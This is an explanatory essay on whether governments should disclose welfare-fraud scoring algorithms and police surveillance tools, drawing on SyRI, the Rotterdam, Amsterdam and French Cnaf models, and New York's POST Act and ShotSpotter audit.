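The government did not publish the risk model, its indicators or the data used in each project. Parliament had seen only a few examples of possible indicators, such as a sharp rise in a bank balance within a year, or having several garages and registering several vehicles in a short time.

The government also withheld the model from the court, arguing that citizens could adjust their conduct if they knew it. That is a reason not to publish the model, but a poor reason to keep it from judges. Without it, the judges could not check the government's main factual claim, that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing records and did not learn or predict anything.

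### The ruling

The Hague District Court agreed with much of the government's argument. It accepted estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and at least €500 million in welfare fraud, thought the state should use new technology to fight fraud, and did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to intrude on private life only as far as necessary and proportionate. The court could not conclude that SyRI met this test without knowing how the model chose people. Without that information, a person named in a risk report would struggle to contest it, and nobody could tell whether the model treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. Each public body also judged for itself whether a project needed its data, and no independent party reviewed the whole project beforehand.

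The court therefore ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, but it refused to order the government to disclose the risk models. It said that the claimants could ask for them in an administrative court, and that the state did not have to hand them over just because the law was flawed. It also left open the possibility that "further legal safeguards" could compensate for secrecy. A confidential inspection by an independent body might have been enough, so the ruling supports auditing surveillance algorithms more than publishing them.

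The court said that a law interfering with private life must be clear enough for people to "regulate their conduct accordingly", which is close to what the government said it feared. The two positions are compatible up to a point, because claimants need to know that they must report a new partner but not that officials will look at their water meter.

### A score with three features

Suppose a city investigates every claimant who scores 10 points or more on the following test.

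| Feature | Points | What a person who knows the rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Very low water use at the claimant's address | 4 | Leave a tap running, for about €60 a year |
| Savings that the tax office knows about but the welfare office does not | 5 | Declare the savings, spend them or hide them better |
| Under 27 years old | 3 | Nothing |

A 25-year-old man has secretly moved in with his partner and has €8,000 of undeclared savings. He scores 12 on the city's fraud test. If the city publishes the test, he can lower his score to 8 by leaving a tap running in his empty flat, and the city will not investigate him. Disclosure would then have helped a cheat, as the Dutch government said it would.

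Publishing the water clue also makes it less fair to honest claimants. Suppose 1,000 claimants use very little water, and 300 of them live elsewhere. If 200 of those 300 start running their taps and the honest claimants change nothing, 800 people will still have low water use, but only 100 of them will be breaking the rules. The share of rule-breakers among claimants with low water use falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent.

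The savings are different, because the man could lower his score to 7 by declaring them, which is what the state wants him to do. The city would then correct his benefit for the savings without an investigation, although it would still not know about the partner. He could instead move the money into a friend's account, but he would have to trust the friend. Whether the city gains from publishing this feature depends on how many people declare their savings and how many hide them.

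He cannot change his age, and a 40-year-old who did the same things would score 9 and escape investigation. Publishing the age rule might embolden a few older cheats, but it would also let everyone ask why the city investigates young people for conduct it overlooks in others.

Disclosure could also help an honest claimant correct an outdated savings record, though she would need only an explanation of her own score to do so.

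### Research on gaming

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. In a 2016 paper of that name, Moritz Hardt and colleagues modeled it as a game in which the designer publishes a rule and each person then decides whether a better result is worth the money or effort of changing what the rule measures. If the man in the example expects an investigation to cost him €3,000, he will pay €60 for water but won't give away €8,000 in savings. A designer who can estimate these costs can adjust the rule, for instance by giving fewer points for low water use and more for the savings.

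Such defenses can hurt honest people. The city could catch the man again by lowering its cut-off to 8 points, but it would then also investigate every claimant under 27 with an outdated savings record. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that making a rule harder to game can also make it harder to pass for people who deserve to, and that disadvantaged groups may bear more of that burden.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied how to design rules that make people put effort into real improvement instead of gaming the rules. A welfare agency can often design such rules because it mainly wants accurate information. If it announces that it compares declared savings with tax records, many people will find it easiest to declare their savings.

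Secrecy can even make a rule less accurate, because people who don't know the rule may still try to game it by guessing from what happened to their friends. Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues found in 2021 that under some conditions these mistaken guesses cause more errors than publishing the rule would. However, all of this work relies on mathematical models of people who carefully weigh whether gaming a rule is worthwhile, and it does not measure how many welfare claimants would read a scoring formula or act on it.

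### Inside Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year. Some only had to show documents, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

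Lighthouse Reports (2023), a nonprofit newsroom, and its partners sent more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries to learn how such systems work. Only Rotterdam handed over a trained model and its code. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but sent charts of each variable. The reporters found that the web page behind the charts contained the real records without names. The city asked them to delete the data, but they kept it for their analysis and planned to destroy it after publication.

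The model used 315 variables, including age, languages, relationships and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, into a score between 0 and 1. To isolate the effect of one characteristic, the reporters made two copies of the data. They might make everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many people in each copy scored above the cutoff for the top 10 percent.

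Lighthouse Reports found that the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag a woman as it was to flag an otherwise identical man. Having poor rather than good Dutch made a person about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged. When the reporters combined several characteristics, the model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as it was to flag a single Dutch man.

These figures don't prove that the model was wrong about any group. The reporters never learned which people in the data had broken the rules, so they could not check whether people with higher scores had broken them more often. The training data also did not represent the city's claimants, because it came partly from tip-offs and from investigations of particular groups.

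But there were other signs that the model was poor. The city's evaluation found it only 50 percent better than choosing people at random. About 21 percent of randomly chosen recipients had broken some rule, many perhaps by mistake, so the model would find a problem with roughly 32 percent of the people it selected. Age was the most influential variable, with younger people scoring higher. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880.

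Knowing that the model gave young people higher risk scores would have helped a cheat very little. Passing the Dutch language test lowered a person's score, but this takes real effort, and the law already requires welfare recipients to learn Dutch. Some of the other variables may have been easy to fake. Still, keeping the whole model secret did much more to shield the city from criticism of the model's most important variable than to stop people from gaming it.

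Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021. According to WIRED, outside auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. The city told the reporters that its own tests had led it to similar conclusions and that it no longer considered the language variables acceptable. It said it wanted the replacement to have "maximum transparency" but declined to share details during development.

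### Amsterdam's trial

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. While developing its own model, Smart Check, it spent hundreds of thousands of euros, hired consultants, tested for bias and asked welfare recipients for their views, according to Lighthouse Reports. When the newsroom asked for the code and documents in 2023, the city supplied them immediately.

Smart Check examined new welfare applications and sent suspicious ones to an investigator. It used 15 variables, none of which directly recorded gender, nationality or ethnicity. The city first tested it on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The table gives the results of Lighthouse Reports' analysis of the original version.

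| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with sound applications that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

A non-Dutch applicant was more likely to face a needless investigation, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. When one group actually has more faulty applications than another, no realistic model can equalize all these measures at once. The city decided to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

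Amsterdam changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases during training, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared in tests. From June to August 2023, the city used the new version on all incoming applications. In use, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam shelved the model in November 2023.

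The results contain no evidence that applicants learned to game the model, though they might have. The extra investigations more likely happened because the city set its threshold badly. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of claimants.

Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, ask whether such programs can ever be fair. Amsterdam's trial is discouraging, but the caseworkers had their own biases and wrongly investigated women more often than men. Openness let outsiders see how the city had chosen its definition of fairness and confirm that the model failed in use, though it did not make the model fair. Rotterdam, by contrast, had scored people for four years before it stopped.

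The trial also offers a way to protect claimants' privacy during an outside review. Amsterdam could not legally share individual records, so the reporters designed tests, the city ran them, and the reporters received only the totals. But they had to trust the city not to invent numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

### France publishes its formula

France offers a more direct test of the gaming objection. Its family benefits agency, Cnaf, serves 13.8 million households and uses a score to help choose whom to check. The agency had refused to release the code of the version in use, but in January 2026 it introduced a new version and published the variables, their weights and the code (Cnaf, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF*, 2026).

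The new score estimates whether a household has received at least €600 too much over six months, whether through fraud or by mistake. It uses 17 variables for periods before France introduced pre-filled income declarations, and 11 for later periods. The variables include the household's income, its average benefits, whether anyone is self-employed and whether it has a child over 19. The agency left out nationality, gender and address. It also left out how often people log in to their accounts or contact the agency, which would have been among the easiest variables to fake.

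Most of the remaining variables are hard to change or appear in official records. To look less suspicious, a claimant would often have to earn more, receive less or file a false statement, which is risky because the agency can compare it with other records.

The most troublesome variable measures how often and by how much a claimant lowers the pre-filled income figures. Lowering them probably raises the score. If so, publishing the variable might discourage cheats from understating their income, as the agency wants, but it might also scare honest claimants out of correcting figures that are too high, and they would then receive too little.

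It is too early to tell whether publication has helped cheats. Cnaf detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million the year before, but both figures predate the release. A fall in detected fraud in 2026 would not prove that people were gaming the score, since pre-filled declarations should also reduce fraud. Any effect would also be hard to find, because the algorithm selected only 6.5 percent of the 2.5 million document checks and visits that staff carried out in 2024.

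### The French lawsuit

La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and 14 other organizations sued in October 2024 over the agency's refusal to abandon the algorithm. The case is before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026) announced that ten more organizations had joined the case, and argued that the court should refer it to the EU Court of Justice. The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026.

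Five days after publishing the new version, the agency filed a brief that still defended keeping the code at issue in the lawsuit secret, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026). The group then asked for the 2018 version, which the agency had been using when the organizations sued. Revealing a retired formula seems unlikely to help anyone cheat unless the new one works in much the same way, and the agency has already published the new one.

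The claimants' best evidence of discrimination is an internal study by the agency's statisticians. It compared the highest-scoring 5 percent of households with all recipients, under both the old and new versions. People receiving several low-income benefits or the allowance for disabled children were overrepresented among the high scorers. The agency now says its study is not reliable enough to prove discrimination. The claimants reply that it covered every recipient in 2024, so it had no sampling error.

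The agency also argues that any method of choosing cases will affect some groups more than others, and that the family details it uses are essential for calculating benefits. The first point is fair, since a household that receives no income-tested benefits cannot be overpaid those benefits. The second is weaker because, as La Quadrature du Net points out, using a child's age to calculate a payment is different from using it to choose whom to investigate.

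The claimants also argue that the score is itself an automated decision, which EU data protection law restricts. The agency says its staff decide whom to check. But according to minutes of its ethics committee, staff check nearly all the files in the top 1 percent of scores, so for those households the score comes close to determining whether they are checked.

The published weights let the claimants challenge particular variables, but the weights alone could not have shown which groups score highest, because that also depends on how the variables combine in real households. A yearly study of results by group might be more useful than the code to people worried about discrimination, and it would barely help cheats.

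### Public and closed registers

All these disputes began with people who knew or suspected that an algorithm existed. The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022 to make this easier to find out, though no law then required agencies to list their systems. The City of Amsterdam explained in its entry for Smart Check that the model was trained on past cases, used 15 data points and passed its results to an employee for checking. A claimant could learn from the entry that the model existed, and a journalist what to ask for, but neither could have calculated a score.

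The AI Act will create an EU-wide register of high-risk AI systems. Public authorities will have to register their use of systems that evaluate people's eligibility for benefits, or that grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Agencies may dispute whether this includes a score that only selects people for a check, just as New York employers argued that their hiring tools fell outside the city's audit law. Agencies might also argue that a simple statistical formula is not AI.

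Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go in a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. These entries mostly give the system's name, provider, purpose and status, and the countries that use it. The Act does not require them to describe the data a system uses or how it works. Few people could use that information to evade a system, so the gaming objection doesn't justify closing the whole section, though police also have operational reasons for secrecy.

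The duties for high-risk systems in these areas were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them until December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reported. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance, so the oldest welfare algorithms could be among the last to appear.

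## New York's law on disclosing police surveillance tools

The public won't be able to see most of the entries on police systems in the EU's register. New York City has taken nearly the opposite approach since 2020, when its Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act began requiring the police department, the NYPD, to publish a policy for each surveillance tool it uses. Police officials had warned that this would help criminals and terrorists evade them. There is no public example of this happening, but many of the policies revealed too little to test the warning properly. The Act also doesn't require the police to show that a tool works. The City Comptroller later checked whether one tool, a gunshot detector called ShotSpotter, did.

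### What the police must publish

New York City Council's *Local Law 65 of 2020* covers any equipment, software or system that can collect, keep, process or share audio, video, location, thermal, biometric or similar information, if the police operate it or direct its use. It exempts routine office equipment, parking ticket devices, internal communications, and cameras that protect city infrastructure.

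The police must write an "impact and use policy" for each tool, covering ten items. They must describe what the tool can do and the rules for using it, including whether they get a court's permission. They must explain how they secure the data, how long they keep it, and which kinds of outside organizations can see it. Other items include training, internal oversight, and any unequal effects the policy might have on groups that the city's human rights law protects.

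The police must post a draft at least 90 days before they use a new tool. The public then has 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner has another 45 to consider the comments and post a final version. The commissioner does not have to change anything, and the City Council can't use the Act to block the tool. Cahn (2019), of the privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (STOP), which campaigned for the bill, told the Council that the bill would ban nothing. Cahn complained that the police had used private and federal money to acquire tools such as fake cell towers without telling the city's lawmakers.

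The Act also requires yearly audits by the city's Department of Investigation. The department's inspector general for the NYPD checks whether the police follow their own policies, and reports suspected violations. This resembles the compliance audit in Illinois, except that the police neither choose nor pay the auditor. The inspector general's recommendations are not binding, but the police must respond to each report within 90 days, according to the NYPD.

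### The police department's objection

According to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New city law compels NYPD to explain surveillance tools and strategies*, council members introduced the bill in March 2017. Police leaders opposed it from the start. Lawrence Byrne, then the NYPD's top lawyer, and John Miller, who ran intelligence and counterterrorism, argued that it would help criminals and terrorists escape detection and would endanger officers.

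The best example given by opponents of the law was undercover work. The Act defines surveillance technology broadly enough to include a recorder hidden in an officer's clothes. If the police published that the recorder transmits by radio, a gang could buy a cheap detector, use it to check everyone it met, and might kill the officer.

A description of what a tool can do also hints at its limits. Someone who learns that police equipment can locate a phone but not read its encrypted messages knows to leave the phone at home and send the messages from somewhere else. Terrorists may plan for months, and could combine details from many policies that each look harmless alone.

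Another problem was that the 90-day rule has no exception for emergencies, so police who wanted a new kind of sensor the day after a bombing would have to wait three months. The 2020 Act also had no exception for information whose disclosure might get somebody hurt.

However, the Act does not require the police to publish the details that would help a suspect most. The table shows how the Act applies to facial recognition.

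| Information | Must the police publish it? | Would it help a suspect escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Police can compare a camera image with arrest photos | Yes | A little, if he didn't already know |
| Whether they need a court's permission | Yes | No |
| How long they keep the data | Yes | Rarely |
| Where the cameras are | No | Yes |
| Whom they are looking for | No | Yes |
| The software's source code | No | Possibly |
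| How often its matches are wrong | No | Hardly |

Wearing a mask is as easy as running the tap in the Dutch welfare example, but robbers already know that shops have cameras, so they wouldn't learn it from a government website. The police could also have described the hidden recorder by writing that undercover officers sometimes record conversations, which people already know from crime films.

The Act largely let the police decide how much detail to disclose. This addressed the fear about officers' safety well, but it also let the department comply without telling the public much.

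### One robot in two camera policies

NYPD deputy commissioner Michael Gerber testified that by February 2025 the department had published 37 policies and amended them 16 times, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's compliance efforts with the POST Act* (2025). The number of policies does not reliably indicate the number of tools, because one policy may cover several.

In 2023, for example, the police tried out the Knightscope K5, a security robot that patrols by itself. They added a few lines to two documents about cameras instead of writing a policy for the robot. NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2026) describes a seven-month trial, and NYPD's *Thermographic Cameras* (2026) describes a six-month trial of a robot that transmits infrared images. Both additions are dated April 11, 2023. A subway passenger who wanted to know what the robot recorded would have had to guess that these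 documents covered it.

Grouping tools also affects timing, because the Act lets the police describe an "enhancement" of an existing tool in an addendum, which needs neither 90 days' notice nor public comments. According to City & State (2024), the police maintained that their new tools were enhancements of technology their policies already covered. That description is fair for a sharper camera lens but much less convincing for a robot, since people may accept a camera on a wall but object to one that follows them down a platform.

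The inspector general's first report, the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), criticized this grouping for limiting public oversight. According to the report, the facial recognition policy largely complied with the Act but gave "minimal information" about how the police used the software, as quoted in Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. The police rejected 14 of the report's 15 recommendations, Seitz reported in the Daily Dot.

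A second report, in May 2024, examined five tools from 2023. The NYC Department of Investigation lists them as a remote-controlled robot called Digidog, a GPS tracker, a mobile fingerprint app, an augmented reality app and the K5. The police were more receptive this time, accepting five recommendations and rejecting two, according to Amsterdam News' *NYPD accepts majority of oversight recommendations* (2025). A third report, in December 2024, found that officers did not always fly drones as the published policy described, amNewYork reported.

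### The 2025 amendments

The New York City Council responded to the grouping with *Local Law 56 of 2025* (2025), which treats tools as distinct if they differ in function. Its examples are flying cameras, cameras on autonomous robots, fixed cameras and cameras with facial recognition. A robot like the K5 would therefore need its own policy and 90 days' notice. If one product appears in several policies, the police must explain publicly why it doesn't need a separate one.

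The police must also name every outside organization that can see the data, whereas the original Act required them to disclose only the type. They must keep an internal record of data they give to US immigration authorities, except in some joint criminal investigations.

The amendments also address part of the safety objection. The police must now publish each product's name and manufacturer. This could be dangerous for something like the undercover recorder, because a gang could look up the manual. But the police may withhold a name that isn't already public if publishing it would endanger people or interfere with an active investigation. If they do, they must give a specific public explanation, and they can't withhold the name from the commissioner of investigation, who may announce that they should have published it.

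This is a better way to protect secrets than California's, which lets AI developers redact their reports with no outside check. But it covers only names. The police still have no express exception for dangerous details in the description of what a tool can do, so they have to protect those details by writing vaguely.

The department had 270 days to rewrite its policies. It issued the revised versions on February 4, 2026, within days of the deadline.

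### A published rule and 26,000 searches

On November 17, 2026, the inspector general reported that the police largely complied with the POST Act but had weak policies and procedures for facial recognition, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. A department can publish everything the Act requires and still supervise its searches badly.

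The department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 facial recognition searches in 2025, roughly a third of them without a supervisor's review. Some investigators also broke department policy by searching with photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for a suspect. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, published these details in *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), a post relaying a report by the news site Patch.

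Learning any of this took an auditor with access to the department's records, because the published policy didn't reveal it. But the policy gave the auditor, and everyone else, a rule to compare the records with. When the Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer, asked for an investigation in August 2025, it quoted the policy's ban on searching outside the department's own photo collection without approval.

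Its letter described the case of Trevis Williams, whom police arrested after a facial recognition search in a public lewdness case. Williams is six feet two inches tall, and said the police were looking for someone eight inches shorter. He spent two days in custody before a court dismissed the charge. Under the department's policy, a match is only an investigative lead and not enough to justify an arrest. But publishing that policy does little to protect people if nobody checks that detectives follow it. Legal Aid counts seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years.

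Gerber conceded to the Council in February 2025 that officers did not always follow the department's policies perfectly, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025).

### Going to court for the records

The POST Act gives the public a summary. People who want the underlying emails, contracts or search records have to request them under New York's Freedom of Information Law, and have often had to sue for them.

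In 2016, before the Act existed, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, asked the police for records on predictive policing, which uses data on past crimes to forecast where new ones will happen. The police refused, partly because the forecasts could show where officers would be and partly to protect the companies whose software they had tested. In December 2017 a Manhattan judge ordered the police to release records of those tests, notes by the official who developed the department's own system, and past forecasts, except those from the most recent six months.

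That delay was a sensible compromise, because a burglar might use tonight's forecast to choose a street, while last year's is useful mainly for checking whether the system kept sending officers to the same neighborhoods. The documents showed that the police had tried three companies' products before building their own. According to the Brennan Center, they also showed that the department kept no log of who created or viewed a forecast, which would make misuse hard to trace. A description of the software's capabilities might not have revealed that the log was missing.

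Amnesty International and STOP fought a longer lawsuit over facial recognition, which lasted five years according to Amnesty International's *USA* (2025). After the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, the groups asked how the police had used the technology on demonstrators. The police refused, arguing among other things that the search would be too burdensome. A state court ordered disclosure in 2022, and the groups published more than 2,700 documents in November 2025, according to JURIST's *Rights groups claim 2,700 NYPD documents disclosed in lawsuit reveal 'surveillance abuses'*.

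According to CounterVortex's *NYPD documents reveal 'surveillance abuses'*, the groups say the records show police using facial recognition on people reported as "suspicious" for speaking a foreign language or wearing culturally distinctive clothing. These examples are good evidence that such searches happened, but not of how common they were, because the plaintiffs selected them.

The department also kept some of its spending secret. Biometric Update's *Appeals court orders NYPD facial recognition contracts made public* reports that an appeals court ordered the department to release surveillance contracts from 2007 to 2020, worth an estimated $3 billion. A special program, which ended after the POST Act passed, had kept the contracts confidential as vital to public safety and defense against terrorism. Aronczyk (2026), in *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system*, reports that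 the city paid for and adopted these systems without the public oversight that cities usually require.

STOP filed another 13 requests in 2023 and 2024, including some about the department's dealings with the data company Palantir and the facial recognition company Clearview AI. By October 2026, the police still had not complied and risked being held in contempt of court, according to *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records* (Pinto, 2026).

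### Whether disclosure has harmed investigations

The department does not appear to have identified any investigation that failed, or any officer who was harmed, because of a POST Act policy or a document it released in these lawsuits. Police officials had good reason to cite such a case when they argued with the inspector general over the level of detail, and when they testified to the Council weeks before it strengthened the law. They could have described a case without naming the people involved, or shown it to the inspector general in confidence.

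This silence is fairly good evidence against the strongest version of the warning. If the policies had given criminals a usable guide, then over six years police should have arrested at least one suspect who had studied them, or the policies should have exposed at least one undercover officer.

It is much weaker evidence that disclosure did no harm at all. A man who reads about phone tracking and leaves his phone at home may never become a suspect, and if he does, detectives won't know why they found no location data. Nobody seems to have looked for such effects systematically. Terrorist attacks are also so rare that six years without a disclosure-related attack would be likely even if the policies had slightly increased the risk.

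The evidence is also limited because the policies were vague. The police can fairly say that the policies caused no harm because they revealed so little, and the more detailed versions have been public only since February 2026. But the police have less reason to complain about a law that let them withhold information they considered dangerous to disclose. The court-ordered records were more specific and also seem to have caused no known harm, though most were several years old when released.

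### What the ShotSpotter audit measured

ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and lampposts. When several of them pick up a bang, the software calculates its location from the small differences in when the sound reached each one. An employee of the company, now called SoundThinking, listens to the recording and alerts the police if it sounds like gunfire. The POST Act requires the police to explain how this works and what they do with the recordings. The ten items they must disclose don't include how often the alerts are right, and the 2025 amendments didn't add it.

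In June 2024, City Comptroller Brad Lander published an audit that compared gunshot-detection alerts from sample months in 2022 and 2023 with what officers recorded when they arrived. Officers confirmed a shooting after 8 to 20 percent of alerts, depending on the month. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, classed 47 as unfounded, and could not determine what had happened in the other 771.

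ShotSpotter had nevertheless met its contract's 90 percent target for avoiding missed shootings in nearly every borough. It could do so even though only 13 percent of its alerts that month led officers to a confirmed shooting. If the police learned of 130 shootings that month and ShotSpotter had detected 122 of them, for example, it would have caught 94 percent of the known shootings. As with the city's audits of hiring tools, the choice of formula largely determines how good the product looks.

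SoundThinking said the Comptroller had badly misread the data. The company has long argued that an unconfirmed alert is not a false alarm, because someone can fire into the air, pick up the casings and leave before the police arrive. The police replied that ShotSpotter gets officers quickly to shootings, including some that nobody reports by phone.

The company's point is strong because the audit can't show how many of the 771 unconfirmed alerts in June were real gunfire. ShotSpotter was right somewhere between 13 percent of the time, if none were, and 95 percent, if all were. The city could narrow that range by firing blanks at known places and times, and by checking a random sample of unconfirmed alerts against nearby video.

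Lander's argument about officers' time was stronger. Officers spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they could not confirm, assuming only one officer went to each. That is three and a half hours for every confirmed shooting, which would be well worth it if ShotSpotter had led them to a wounded person nobody had called about, but mostly a waste if a neighbor had already dialed 911. The most useful figure would therefore be the number of shootings that police learned about only from ShotSpotter.

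Lander recommended that the police not renew the contract without a fuller evaluation, but they renewed it in December 2024. The audit could not stop them, but it gave the Council and the public figures to debate without revealing where any microphone was. A gunman would learn almost nothing useful from a confirmation rate of 13 percent, since officers went to the unconfirmed alerts too. Security is therefore a weaker objection to publishing a tool's results than to describing its capabilities, and the description is what New York made compulsory.
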